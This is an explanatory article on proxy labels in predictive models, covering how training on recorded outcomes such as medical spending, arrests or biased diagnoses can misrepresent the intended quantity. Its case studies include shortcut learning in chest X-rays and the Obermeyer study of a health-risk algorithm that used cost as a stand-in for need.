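# Proxy targets in predictive systems: when a model learns something other than what its builders meant

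## What a trained model predicts

A predictive system estimates something its users do not know, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, how ill a patient will become, or which of two answers a reader would prefer. Engineers usually build one by collecting past cases with recorded outcomes. A program then searches for a rule that reproduces those outcomes from the other facts recorded about each case. This works well when the recorded outcome is what the users care about, but often it is only a stand-in. For example, a hospital has exact figures for what it spent on each patient but none for how much care each patient needed. Similarly, police files record arrests, but many crimes never lead to one.

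Y* is the intended quantity, which is what people want to know when they consult a prediction. Y is the label, the recorded value that the model learns to predict. A proxy label is one that builders use in place of the intended quantity because it is what they have. Google's *Datasets*, a teaching page for developers, illustrates the difference between direct and proxy labels with a shop that wants to send coupons to bicycle owners. A column headed "bicycle owner" would be a direct label. A column showing who recently bought a bicycle is a fairly good proxy, though some of those bicycles were gifts.

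Sometimes Y and Y* are the same. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used a pastor's lists of births and deaths in Breslau to work out what a life annuity should cost. The English crown was charging buyers of every age fourteen times the yearly payout, which was too little for the young and too much for the old. Halley needed to know the ages at which people die, and the parishes had recorded those ages.

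### Training on labelled records

The standard method today is supervised learning. Each past case in the training data pairs features X, the facts the model may use (age, test results, earlier admissions), with a label Y. The model is a function f that turns features into a prediction. A loss function measures each error, and a common choice is the squared error, (f(X) − Y)². Training means searching functions of a chosen form for one with a small average loss on the training records.

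A function can do well on those records by memorising them. Builders therefore hold some records back, train the model on the rest, and measure its loss on the held-out records. Hardt and Recht define the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's average loss on its training records and its average loss in the whole population. Builders usually estimate this gap with a held-out test. The usual theory assumes that the training records, the held-out records and the future cases all come from the same population of pairs (X, Y).

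What does a model trained this way end up predicting? Suppose three patients have identical features, and their recorded bills are 2, 3 and 10 thousand dollars. The model cannot tell them apart, so it has to give all three the same number. If it predicts 3, the squared errors are 1, 0 and 49, which add up to 50. If it predicts 5, the average bill, they are 9, 4 and 25, which add up to 38, and no other number does better. The general rule, for cases with features x and a prediction c, is

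E[(Y − c)² | X = x] = Var(Y | X = x) + (E[Y | X = x] − c)²

where E means an average and Var a variance. The variance is the spread of the records among similar cases, and no prediction can alter it. The other term vanishes when c equals E[Y | X = x]. So with enough records and a flexible enough form of function, minimising squared error drives the model towards E[Y|X], the average record for similar cases. For a yes/no label coded as 1 or 0, that average is the share of similar cases with a recorded "yes", and people can read it as a probability.

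Y* appears nowhere in this calculation. Two towns with the same records and very different amounts of illness would produce the same model.

### Two groups, equally ill

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group have a certain illness. People in group A see doctors readily, and their records contain 80% of the true cases, while group B's records contain only half. No healthy person has a recorded diagnosis, so the records contain 160 diagnoses for A and 100 for B. If the only useful feature is one that reveals the group, such as a postcode, a model trained on these records learns a risk of 16% for A and 10% for B. A clinic that offered 1,000 screening places to the people with the highest predicted risks would fill every place from group A and miss all 200 ill people in group B.

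This model is perfectly calibrated against the records. A model is calibrated if, among the people it gives a score r, a share r turn out positive. Here, exactly 16% of the people scored at 16% have a recorded diagnosis, as do exactly 10% of those scored at 10%.

A held-out test would not expose the problem, because the held-out labels come from the same doctors and the same clinics. The learned model is wrong, but it would score better on this test than a model that gives everybody the true risk of 20%. The table compares the two. It includes the AUC, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

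| Test | Learned model (16% and 10%) | True-risk model (20% for all) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error against the records | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Mean squared error against actual illness | 0.166 | 0.160 |
| AUC against the records | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| AUC against actual illness | 0.50 | 0.50 |

On the records, the learned model has the smaller error and some apparent skill at picking out the sick. That skill is an ability to pick out people whose illness gets written down. A team that had somehow built the true-risk model would watch it lose, and would probably throw it away. (AUC has a further weakness even when the labels are sound. Hardt and Recht draw two models with equal AUC, and when both must keep false alarms below 10%, one finds up to 80% of the positives and the other only 50%.)

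The perfect calibration in each group is not a coincidence. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *Group calibration is a byproduct of unconstrained learning*, proved that under squared error a model's average calibration error across groups is at most twice the square root of its excess loss, which is how much its loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor that sees both the features and the group. When the features reveal the group, ordinary training reduces the excess loss, so the model becomes calibrated by group without anyone aiming for it. Their experiments on the Adult data set, a collection of US census records labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000, agreed with the theory. But the theorem holds for any target Y, even a poor proxy, so a vendor who shows that a risk score is equally well calibrated for every group has mostly shown that the training worked.

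The example depends on the postcode. Without any feature that reveals the group, the model would give everyone 13%, which is too low but equally low for both groups. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports evidence of this in real data. Label bias widened the disparity between groups most where the features were strong clues to group membership. In two data sets with weak clues, even the maximum amount of label bias made no significant difference.

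*More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) describes a simulation in which testing on recorded labels gave a misleading picture of how a model changed as its data set grew. In the Adult data, about a third of the men have the high-income label, compared with about a tenth of the women. The researchers treated income as a proxy for what a person's skills deserve, and simulated that Y* by switching randomly chosen women from "low" to "high" until the two rates matched. They then trained models on the original labels, starting with ten people and adding more labels up to a budget of 200, using a method that chooses new cases partly to shrink the gap between the sexes. Measured against the recorded labels, the model was more accurate for women than for men and the gap narrowed as data were added, but measured against the simulated Y*, it was less accurate for women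 and the gap widened.

Since the researchers made up that Y*, the result shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. Their other experiment used real human labels for offensive language in 1,471 tweets and produced the same reversal. They set up a worst case there too, by keeping the label for each tweet from whichever annotator showed the largest disparity between dialects.

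### Noise and bias

Every large file contains mistakes, and many of them do little harm. It depends on whether they cancel out. The average record splits into two parts:

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X]

The last term is the average recording error among people with the same features. If a nurse misreads a scale, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors average out near zero. Such errors are called random label noise. They make training slower and less precise, but with more records the model's predictions still approach E[Y*|X]. Label bias is a systematic difference between Y and Y* that does not average out, so with more records the model only estimates the wrong value more precisely.

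With yes/no labels, even random mistakes shift the numbers. If a clerk flips one entry in ten at random, a true rate of 20% becomes a recorded rate of 26%. But the shift is the same for everyone at the same risk, and people at higher risk still get higher scores. Uniform under-recording doesn't favor either group. If the records had contained 80% of the illness in both groups, the model would have learned a rate of 16% for both. That would underestimate how many people are ill, but the screening places could still be shared out fairly. Group A got every place because the records contained 80% of its illness and only 50% of the other group's.

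Li and colleagues reserve the term "label bias" for cases where the chance that the label matches Y* varies between groups. In the invented example, the records are right about 96% of the people in A and 90% of those in B, so an auditor who checked entries at random might well judge the file accurate. Li and colleagues also point out that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. The same column can be a sound label for one purpose and a biased one for another, because Y* depends on what the prediction is for.

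### Agreement with the labels as a standard of accuracy

Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, objects to measuring a model's accuracy by how well it reproduces the labels in a reliable and representative data set. One example is a skin cancer screening tool that learns from biopsy results. Doctors in the US typically diagnose Black patients at a later stage of the disease, so early cancers in Black patients may be scarce in the data, even if the biopsies are excellent and the data represent medical practice faithfully. A doctor who consults the tool wants to know what diagnosis a patient would have received if practice had been equally reliable for everyone. That situation is counterfactual, meaning it did not occur, so no hospital has records of it.

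Tal uses the term "target specification bias" for the mismatch between the variable the labels stand for and the one decision-makers have defined. Tal distinguishes it from "label bias", which in that paper means only a difference between the recorded labels and the labels the collectors meant to record. If label bias instead covers any systematic difference between Y and Y*, target specification bias is one form of it. Tal's distinction is still useful because careful record-keeping can remove label bias in the narrow sense but not target specification bias. In a later summary of the paper, Tal adds that better data tends to make target specification bias more pronounced, because the effects behind it are real features of how hospitals treat people.

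Tal argues that engineers confuse the labels with the target they were supposed to stand for if they object that machine learning never promised counterfactuals and that a model has done its job when it reproduces reliable labels on new patients. Tal grants that matching labels is a good internal check, for instance against memorised training data, and that it may be enough for low-stakes uses such as shopping recommendations. But reporting the resulting figure to a physician is misleading, because the physician will take "accurate" to mean accurate about patients.

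Physicists who build atomic clocks face the same difficulty. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, and no laboratory has one. So besides comparing a clock with the best one available, they estimate how far that reference clock strays from the definition, and they include the remaining uncertainty in the result. For example, they measure the clock's frequency at different atomic densities and extrapolate to zero density. Such estimates require a theory of what causes the clock's errors. Taking more readings from the same clock would not help, and Tal argues that, similarly, collecting more data from the same hospital would not reveal a bias that comes from how that hospital treats its patients.

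### Measurement and prediction

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) splits the work of building a model into two steps. In the measurement step, the builders decide how to estimate Y* from what the files contain. In the prediction step, they train a model to get from the features X to that estimate. Courses teach the prediction step, and builders can test it on held-out records. The measurement step rests on assumptions about how Y relates to Y*, which builders cannot check on held-out records because those records don't contain Y* either.

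Builders take the measurement step in every project, usually without noticing. When they pick a column and train on it, they in effect assume that Y = Y*. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes this common practice as brittle, since the measured performance can depend heavily on which proxy the builders picked. It can also lead them to approve a model that is very good at predicting something it should not predict, such as race or gender. Some current work models the measurement step explicitly. The method in *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) is meant to recover the true outcome from a misreported one using extra variables that the reporting errors do not affect, though it needs its own assumptions.

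Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a predictive model. In 66 of them, the design treated the label and the intended quantity as the same, gave the person and the model the same information, and did not let decisions affect outcomes. This is harmless for some tasks, such as one experiment in which people estimated a number of jellybeans, which their guesses could not change. These assumptions are much harder to justify in a hospital or a court.

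They list five ways in which the labels can go wrong:

- Outcome measurement error: the label differs systematically from the quantity that people want to know.
- Intervention effects: a past decision, such as a treatment, changed the outcome that somebody later recorded.
- Selective labels: the files contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision.
- Selection bias: past decisions depended on people's characteristics, so the outcome data over-represent some groups and under-represent others.
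- Confounding: something missing from the files influenced both the past decision and the outcome.

Measurement error can arise in any task. The other four faults arise only when a decision affects the outcome or whether anyone records it, as is the case in most consequential uses of prediction. A single task can also have several faults. For example, a court may want to know which defendants would commit a crime if released before trial. It has rearrest records only for the defendants it released, whom it did not choose at random. The judge may have relied on something said in the courtroom that no clerk wrote down. The rearrest records also show what the police did, which is not the same as whether the defendant committed a crime.

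## Why the people who train a model may misread its records

Most records that engineers train models on existed before anyone planned a model. A clinic enters a diagnosis code so that an insurer will pay for the visit, and a police officer files an arrest report so that a prosecutor can bring a case. Each entry only has to be good enough for its original purpose. An engineer who opens the file years later sees a column headed "diagnosis" or "offence" and has probably never spoken to anyone who filled it in.

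An entry in a record may not mean what its label suggests. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, point out that the date beside a diabetes code is the day a doctor made the diagnosis, and the disease may have begun long before. The billing code for a visit may reflect what insurers reimburse more than why the patient came. They also cite a study in which payments for depression screening greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses, which someone looking only at the records could mistake for an outbreak of depression.

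Sick people also leave more records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the files of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade patients by how ill they are, and those in class 4 had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest. Keeping only the patients with "enough data" therefore selects a sicker group, even when a researcher does it out of caution. Other people are missing because of where they get their care. Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) report in *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider who uses electronic records.

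Even a few misread files can distort a result. *Bias Associated with Mining Electronic Health Records* (Hripcsak, Knirsch and colleagues, 2011) compared a carefully checked set of pneumonia cases with the results of a simple automatic search of the records. The search came close overall, but errors in a minority of cases substantially shifted the measured death rate.

The people who use a model may know even less about its records. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that some public agencies have neither the data nor the staff to train a model, so they adopt a public one or buy one from a vendor. The developers usually built that model for a different population or task, and the agency can't rely on the vendor's performance figures.

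### How one company chose its label

A team may arrive at its label by elimination, as one option after another turns out to be unavailable, though textbooks tend to present the label as something the builders choose at the start. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe a case from six months of fieldwork, including more than 50 interviews, at a large US e-commerce and media company where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

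At first the staff disagreed about what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brings the dealer business, and settled on defining one as a person the dealer could finance. Dealers had different rules for this, so the natural label was each dealer's past decisions. But few dealers shared those decisions with CarCorp, since they had little reason to. The company had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges. Market research and trade wisdom suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

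So Y* was the quality of a lead and Y was a credit score above 500, with two other quantities in between. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Errors build up along the chain. If each of the three links gives the wrong yes/no answer for a random 10% of people, the first and last quantities agree for only about 76% of people.

The change of label would also have affected which borrowers dealers heard about. If CarCorp had matched people to dealers, a person whom most dealers would refuse could still have reached the one most likely to lend. With the cut-off, the company might never have passed on anyone below 500, even if dealers had lent to such people before. But matching would have reproduced whatever biases the dealers already had, so Passi and Barocas do not conclude that it was fairer. The staff discussed what data they had, what more data would cost, and whether the model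 worked, but they did not openly debate the ethics of either design.

Many people had scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and the best attempts to separate them were barely better than chance. The company halted the project. When a business analyst explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to tell one kind of bad credit from another. He did not mention the original question of what makes a lead good for a dealer.

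This abandoned project shows how a team can end up with a distant proxy through a series of steps that each looked reasonable. Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several other projects at the same firm, but their study doesn't show how common the problem is elsewhere.

### Why data problems go unnoticed

In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who build AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer diagnosis and landslide detection. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the US, and 14 in East and West African countries. Nearly all (92%) reported at least one "data cascade", in which a problem with the data causes compounding harms later on, and 45.3% reported two or more in a given project. The figures come from practitioners' own accounts in interviews about data quality, and the researchers recruited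 partly through personal contacts. They show that the problem is familiar to practitioners, but do not estimate what share of AI projects go wrong.

| Source of the cascade | Practitioners affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A changeable physical world | 54.7% | Weather moves a traffic camera, and the model fails to detect violations |
| Too little knowledge of the field | 43.4% | A team does not realise that its data omit most poaching attacks |
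| Conflicting incentives | 32.1% | Field workers leave a GPS app recording every hour instead of every five minutes |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% | Engineers guess the time stamps on power plant data and get them wrong |

In the poaching case, a wildlife project in India had already deployed its model when patrollers objected that the predicted locations were wrong. The team and the patrollers worked out that most past attacks had never entered the data. Patrollers were already short of resources, and following the model might have led them to concentrate on some areas while poachers moved to others. Sambasivan and colleagues point out that a held-out test would not reveal a gap like this.

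Their interviews suggest that engineers don't find these problems sooner partly because publications about new models lead to jobs and prestige, while careful work on data is slow and hard for others to see. Training also seems to contribute, since courses mostly use small, tidy data sets that someone else has prepared. The practitioners knew that data quality mattered, but some cascades still took two or three years to come to light.

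The people who enter the data may have little reason to do it carefully. One community health worker in India had stopped making an effort because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month regardless of the quality of the records. In a few cases, field workers made entries up. An engineer who receives the finished file is unlikely to notice this. Some errors also can't be fixed. One practitioner who worked with insurance data estimated that 10–15% of past claims decisions were wrong, with no way to correct them.

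### Zeros that do not mean zero

A single code can mislead even when everyone has followed the rules for entering it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, studied a data set of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died. The purpose was to predict each patient's risk of death, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Their model has the form

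log-odds of death = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where b is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. Log-odds are a way of expressing a probability so that separate contributions can be added together. The advantage of this form is that a doctor can look at the curves one at a time.

The curve for heart rate looked strange because predicted risk was high at very low and very high rates but flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. When the researchers checked the data, they found no patient with a recorded rate in that range, which includes nearly every healthy adult. For 91% of patients, the rate was recorded as 0. The hospitals had apparently used 0 both for rates they considered normal and for rates nobody had measured. The training data therefore contained no evidence about patients with a recorded rate of 80, and Caruana and colleagues were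 unsure what risk the model should predict for them.

Blood urea nitrogen is a laboratory measurement that rises with kidney damage, among other things. Most patients also had a 0 for this measurement, usually because nobody had ordered the test, and the model gave these patients a lower risk. The likely reason is that doctors do not order the test for patients who appear healthy, so the model was in effect using the doctors' judgment.

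Suppose, for example, that a hospital receives 1,000 patients and its doctors order the test for the 300 who look ill. Of those 300, 60 die, as do 14 of the other 700. A model trained on these records learns to assign a 2% risk of death to patients whose result is blank. Suppose another hospital then receives the same mix of patients on a night when its laboratory is closed. Every result is blank, so a model with no other information gives every patient a 2% risk, although the true average is 7.4%. A held-out test at the first hospital would not have revealed this problem, because a blank there always meant that the patient had not looked ill to the doctors.

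Caruana and colleagues found these patterns because they could read the curves. They expected that less readable methods, such as neural networks, would learn similar patterns without anyone noticing. (Their model also learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, which was a result of the treatment that asthmatic patients received.)

### A misleading input is different from a wrong target

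In the blood urea example, the fault is in a feature whose meaning depends on what the staff did. The label, whether a patient died, is about as reliable as any fact a hospital records. CarCorp's problem was its label, because it predicted credit scores and its dealers wanted to know something else. Perfect information about every applicant would only have helped it predict credit scores more precisely.

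In the notation of the previous section, a wrong target makes E[Y|X] the wrong quantity, however good X is. When an input is misleading, Y may be exactly Y*, but the relationship between X and Y depends on the habits of a particular institution. If S is the institution, the model learns E[Y | X, S = the training hospital], and its users then apply it at other institutions.

Misleading inputs and wrong targets need different fixes, so a better label would not fix the blanks, and better heart-rate records would not have helped CarCorp. Testing the model at a second hospital may reveal a misleading input, but it will not reveal a wrong target if both hospitals record the same wrong thing. Whether an input is misleading also depends on how the model is used. A blank can remain a useful clue within the hospital that produced it for as long as the doctors there keep the same habits.

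### When the timing of a test is more informative than the result

Agniel and colleagues measured how strong such clues can be. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen within one year at two large Boston hospitals, and tried to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they compared how well the result predicted survival with how well the timing of the order did. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week, and the time since the patient last had the same test. All their models also included age, sex and race.

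For 233 of the 272 tests, whether the test had been ordered at all was associated with survival. An order was usually associated with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests and others typical of routine check-ups, it was associated with higher survival. Among 210 tests that patients had often had at least twice, the result, the timing or both improved the prediction of survival for 174. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of those 174.

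The white blood cell count is a good example, because an abnormal count is a recognised sign of illness.

| White blood cell count | Alive after three years |
|---|---|
| Normal, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Abnormally low, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous count | 78.9% |
| Abnormally low, at least a year after the previous count | 97.4% |
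| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous count | 95.3% |

Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a laboratory test ordered at 4 am is a sign of concern, whatever the result. Part of the effect arises because more of the early tests are for patients already staying in hospital, but this did not explain all of it. Some substances in the blood also rise and fall naturally over the day, so the hour of a test does not reflect only how the hospital works.

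Agniel and colleagues object to calling these effects noise. The hour at which a doctor orders a test reflects the doctor's experience and intuition, which the files often do not record in any other form, and for most tests the best model used both timing and result. Their objection is fair if the aim is, for example, to adjust a study for how ill its patients were. Timing is less helpful for advising the doctor who ordered the test, since the prediction then partly repeats the doctor's own worry. Agniel and colleagues kept their models simple to compare the two kinds of information, and they caution that a full model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals they studied.

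Researchers now expect this problem and try to measure it. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) notes that doctors test more often as the disease gets worse and often order tests because they already suspect a problem, and it lists both as sources of bias. The team used a separate model to fill in missing values for 39 laboratory measurements. The prediction model still had some information about which tests doctors had ordered, so the team ran control analyses to measure how much that information contributed.

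### X-rays that identify the hospital

Images can present these difficulties too, even though an X-ray is a direct picture of the body. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used convolutional neural networks, a standard type of program for classifying images.

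One network learned to identify the source of an X-ray and was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Technicians place a small metal marker beside the patient to show left and right, and the markers differed between sites, but most individual regions of the image were enough to identify the source.

This matters because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%). Consider a rule that ignores the lungs entirely and gives every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image. If p is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and q is the share of the other images that do, then

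AUC = ½ + (p − q)/2

In this data set p is about 0.91 and q is about 0.20, so the rule has an AUC of roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on their test images. Many readers would take that figure as evidence of diagnostic skill.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sources combined. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the two sources apart. On the Indiana images, its AUC was 0.815.

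To check this explanation, the researchers built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sources. Each set had 10,000 patients from each source and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two sources | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
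| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the source became a better clue to the disease, the network did better on images from the familiar hospitals and worse on those from the unfamiliar one in Indiana. This evidence is strong because the researchers controlled the imbalance. The individual Indiana figures are less certain, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. Networks trained on images from a single source also did about as well in Indiana as on new images from their own source, so performance does not always drop at a new hospital.

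A model trained and used within one hospital can still have this problem. Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the difference between the scanners only when they later looked at the images by hand.

The Mount Sinai labels may also have been a problem. The software Zech and colleagues used to label those images counted a scan as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore have come from the labelling, and training would have rewarded a network that recognised the hospital and predicted that difference.

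*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) describes how Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate. A knee joint contains no record of meals, but an X-ray may hold traces of the clinic, the machine or the patient's background, any of which could be associated with diet. The network also produced heat maps, which are supposed to show which parts of an image influenced a prediction, and these gave the false impression that it had found something in the knee.

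More recent work has found that such shortcuts persist. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds a single artificial abnormality to a chest X-ray that had none. When its developers tested existing models on the altered images, the predicted probability of other abnormalities also rose. Lung and heart conditions often occur together, so this inference is reasonable, but it means the predictions were not based only on what was in the image. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) gives further examples, including models that detect a collapsed lung by the drain doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The paper also warns that many developers now build on the same large pre-trained models, so one shortcut can spread to many different tools.

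It can be hard to tell whether a model relies on a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reports tests of how well networks performed when parts of medical images were covered. For chest X-rays, the results gave strong evidence that the networks relied on irrelevant regions. For photographs of the eye used to detect glaucoma, the same test showed no sign of a shortcut. According to the paper, heat maps may not settle the question either, because a network can focus on the correct part of the eye and still use the wrong feature.

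## Medical spending used as a measure of medical need

Many US health systems run high-risk care management programmes for people with complicated long-term illnesses. These programmes provide a dedicated team of nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. They are expensive, so places are scarce, and health systems rely on commercial software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people in the US each year.

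*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used of these products. Outside researchers can usually see only such a product's outputs, but this team also had its inputs, the definition of its label, and records of how ill the patients later were. The article does not name the product, but the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies it as Impact Pro, which Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals.

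Ideally, places in the programme would go to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating benefit is hard because it means comparing how each patient would do with and without it. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and developers use future spending as a proxy for need. As at CarCorp, the proxies form a chain, from benefit to need to cost. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the step from need to cost.

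### The patients and the score

The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The patients were enrolled in "risk-based" insurance contracts, under which the hospital bears some of the financial risk of their care. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. All of them were insured, 71.2% commercially and the rest through Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65.

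For each patient, the software used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs. It left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the programme would help.

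### Equal costs, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues used a calibration test:

E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

R is the risk score, and W and B are the White and Black groups. The equation holds if, among patients with the same score, the average outcome is the same in both groups. The equation can be applied to any outcome, so the study tested it with both cost and health.

Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar medical costs, so a vendor who checked only costs would have found little to fix. At the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

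The score failed the test for health, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier medical studies, the researchers calculated that differences of this size imply differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30% respectively. The programme could have changed the health of patients with high scores, but the researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large effect.

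The researchers also simulated what would happen to enrolment if the gap in health disappeared. They took a White patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of the group above it from 17.7% to 46.5%.

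That figure shows how uneven the cut-off was, but a hospital could not expect to reach it with a better model, because the simulation used patients' actual numbers of conditions, which nobody knows in advance. When the researchers trained a model to predict those numbers, Black patients made up 26.7% of its top group.

### Why similar costs concealed a difference in illness

Black patients in the whole sample had higher average costs than White patients, which does not look like evidence that they received too little care, but they were also much sicker.

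| Average per patient per year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Spending was 12% higher for Black patients than for White patients, but Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same number of conditions, spending was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients. When they compared patients with the same specific illnesses, it was $1,144 lower. Black patients also had lower spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

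A simple calculation shows why a score that treats the groups equally on cost has to treat them unequally on health. Suppose each chronic condition adds s dollars to a patient's average bill, and that spending on Black patients is d dollars lower at any given level of illness. Let n_W and n_B be the average numbers of conditions among White and Black patients who have the same score. If their average costs are equal, then

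s × n_W = s × n_B − d, so n_B − n_W = d / s

In an invented example, each condition adds $3,000 to a patient's medical spending, and $1,800 less is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Black patients would then have, on average, 0.6 more conditions than White patients with the same score. Making the model better at predicting cost would not remove this gap.

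Leaving out race doesn't remove the gap either. Past costs and procedures reflect how much care a person has been getting, and someone who rarely saw a specialist last year will probably cost less next year too. Adding race can widen the gap. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) found this in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, using an artificial data set that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential records. When they trained a cost model without race, White patients had somewhat higher costs than Black patients with the same score, and Black patients had more chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at costs might add race to correct the difference. When Mhasawade and colleagues did this, costs evened out at the 55th percentile, but the gap in chronic conditions grew. In terms of the calculation above, the original model's error on cost had been keeping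 the health gap below d / s.

Obermeyer and colleagues could not tell from their data why less was spent on Black patients, but they discuss two explanations from earlier research. One is poverty, which can keep even insured people from getting care because they live far from a clinic, lack transport, or cannot get away from work or children. The other is the relationship between patients and doctors. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted significantly more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients may also contribute. The score understates Black patients' medical need whichever explanation matters more.

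### Three models with different targets

To see how much depended on the label, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in their target, and none used race. One predicted total cost, and another predicted "avoidable" cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted health, measured by the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year.

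The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile. It gives their share of all costs and conditions in the test data, and the percentage of them who were Black.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
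| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models look fairly similar on the usual measures of performance. Each was the best at predicting its own target and reasonably good at predicting the other two. But the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as large under the chronic conditions model as under the cost model. A team that chose its label based only on predictive performance could easily have missed this difference.

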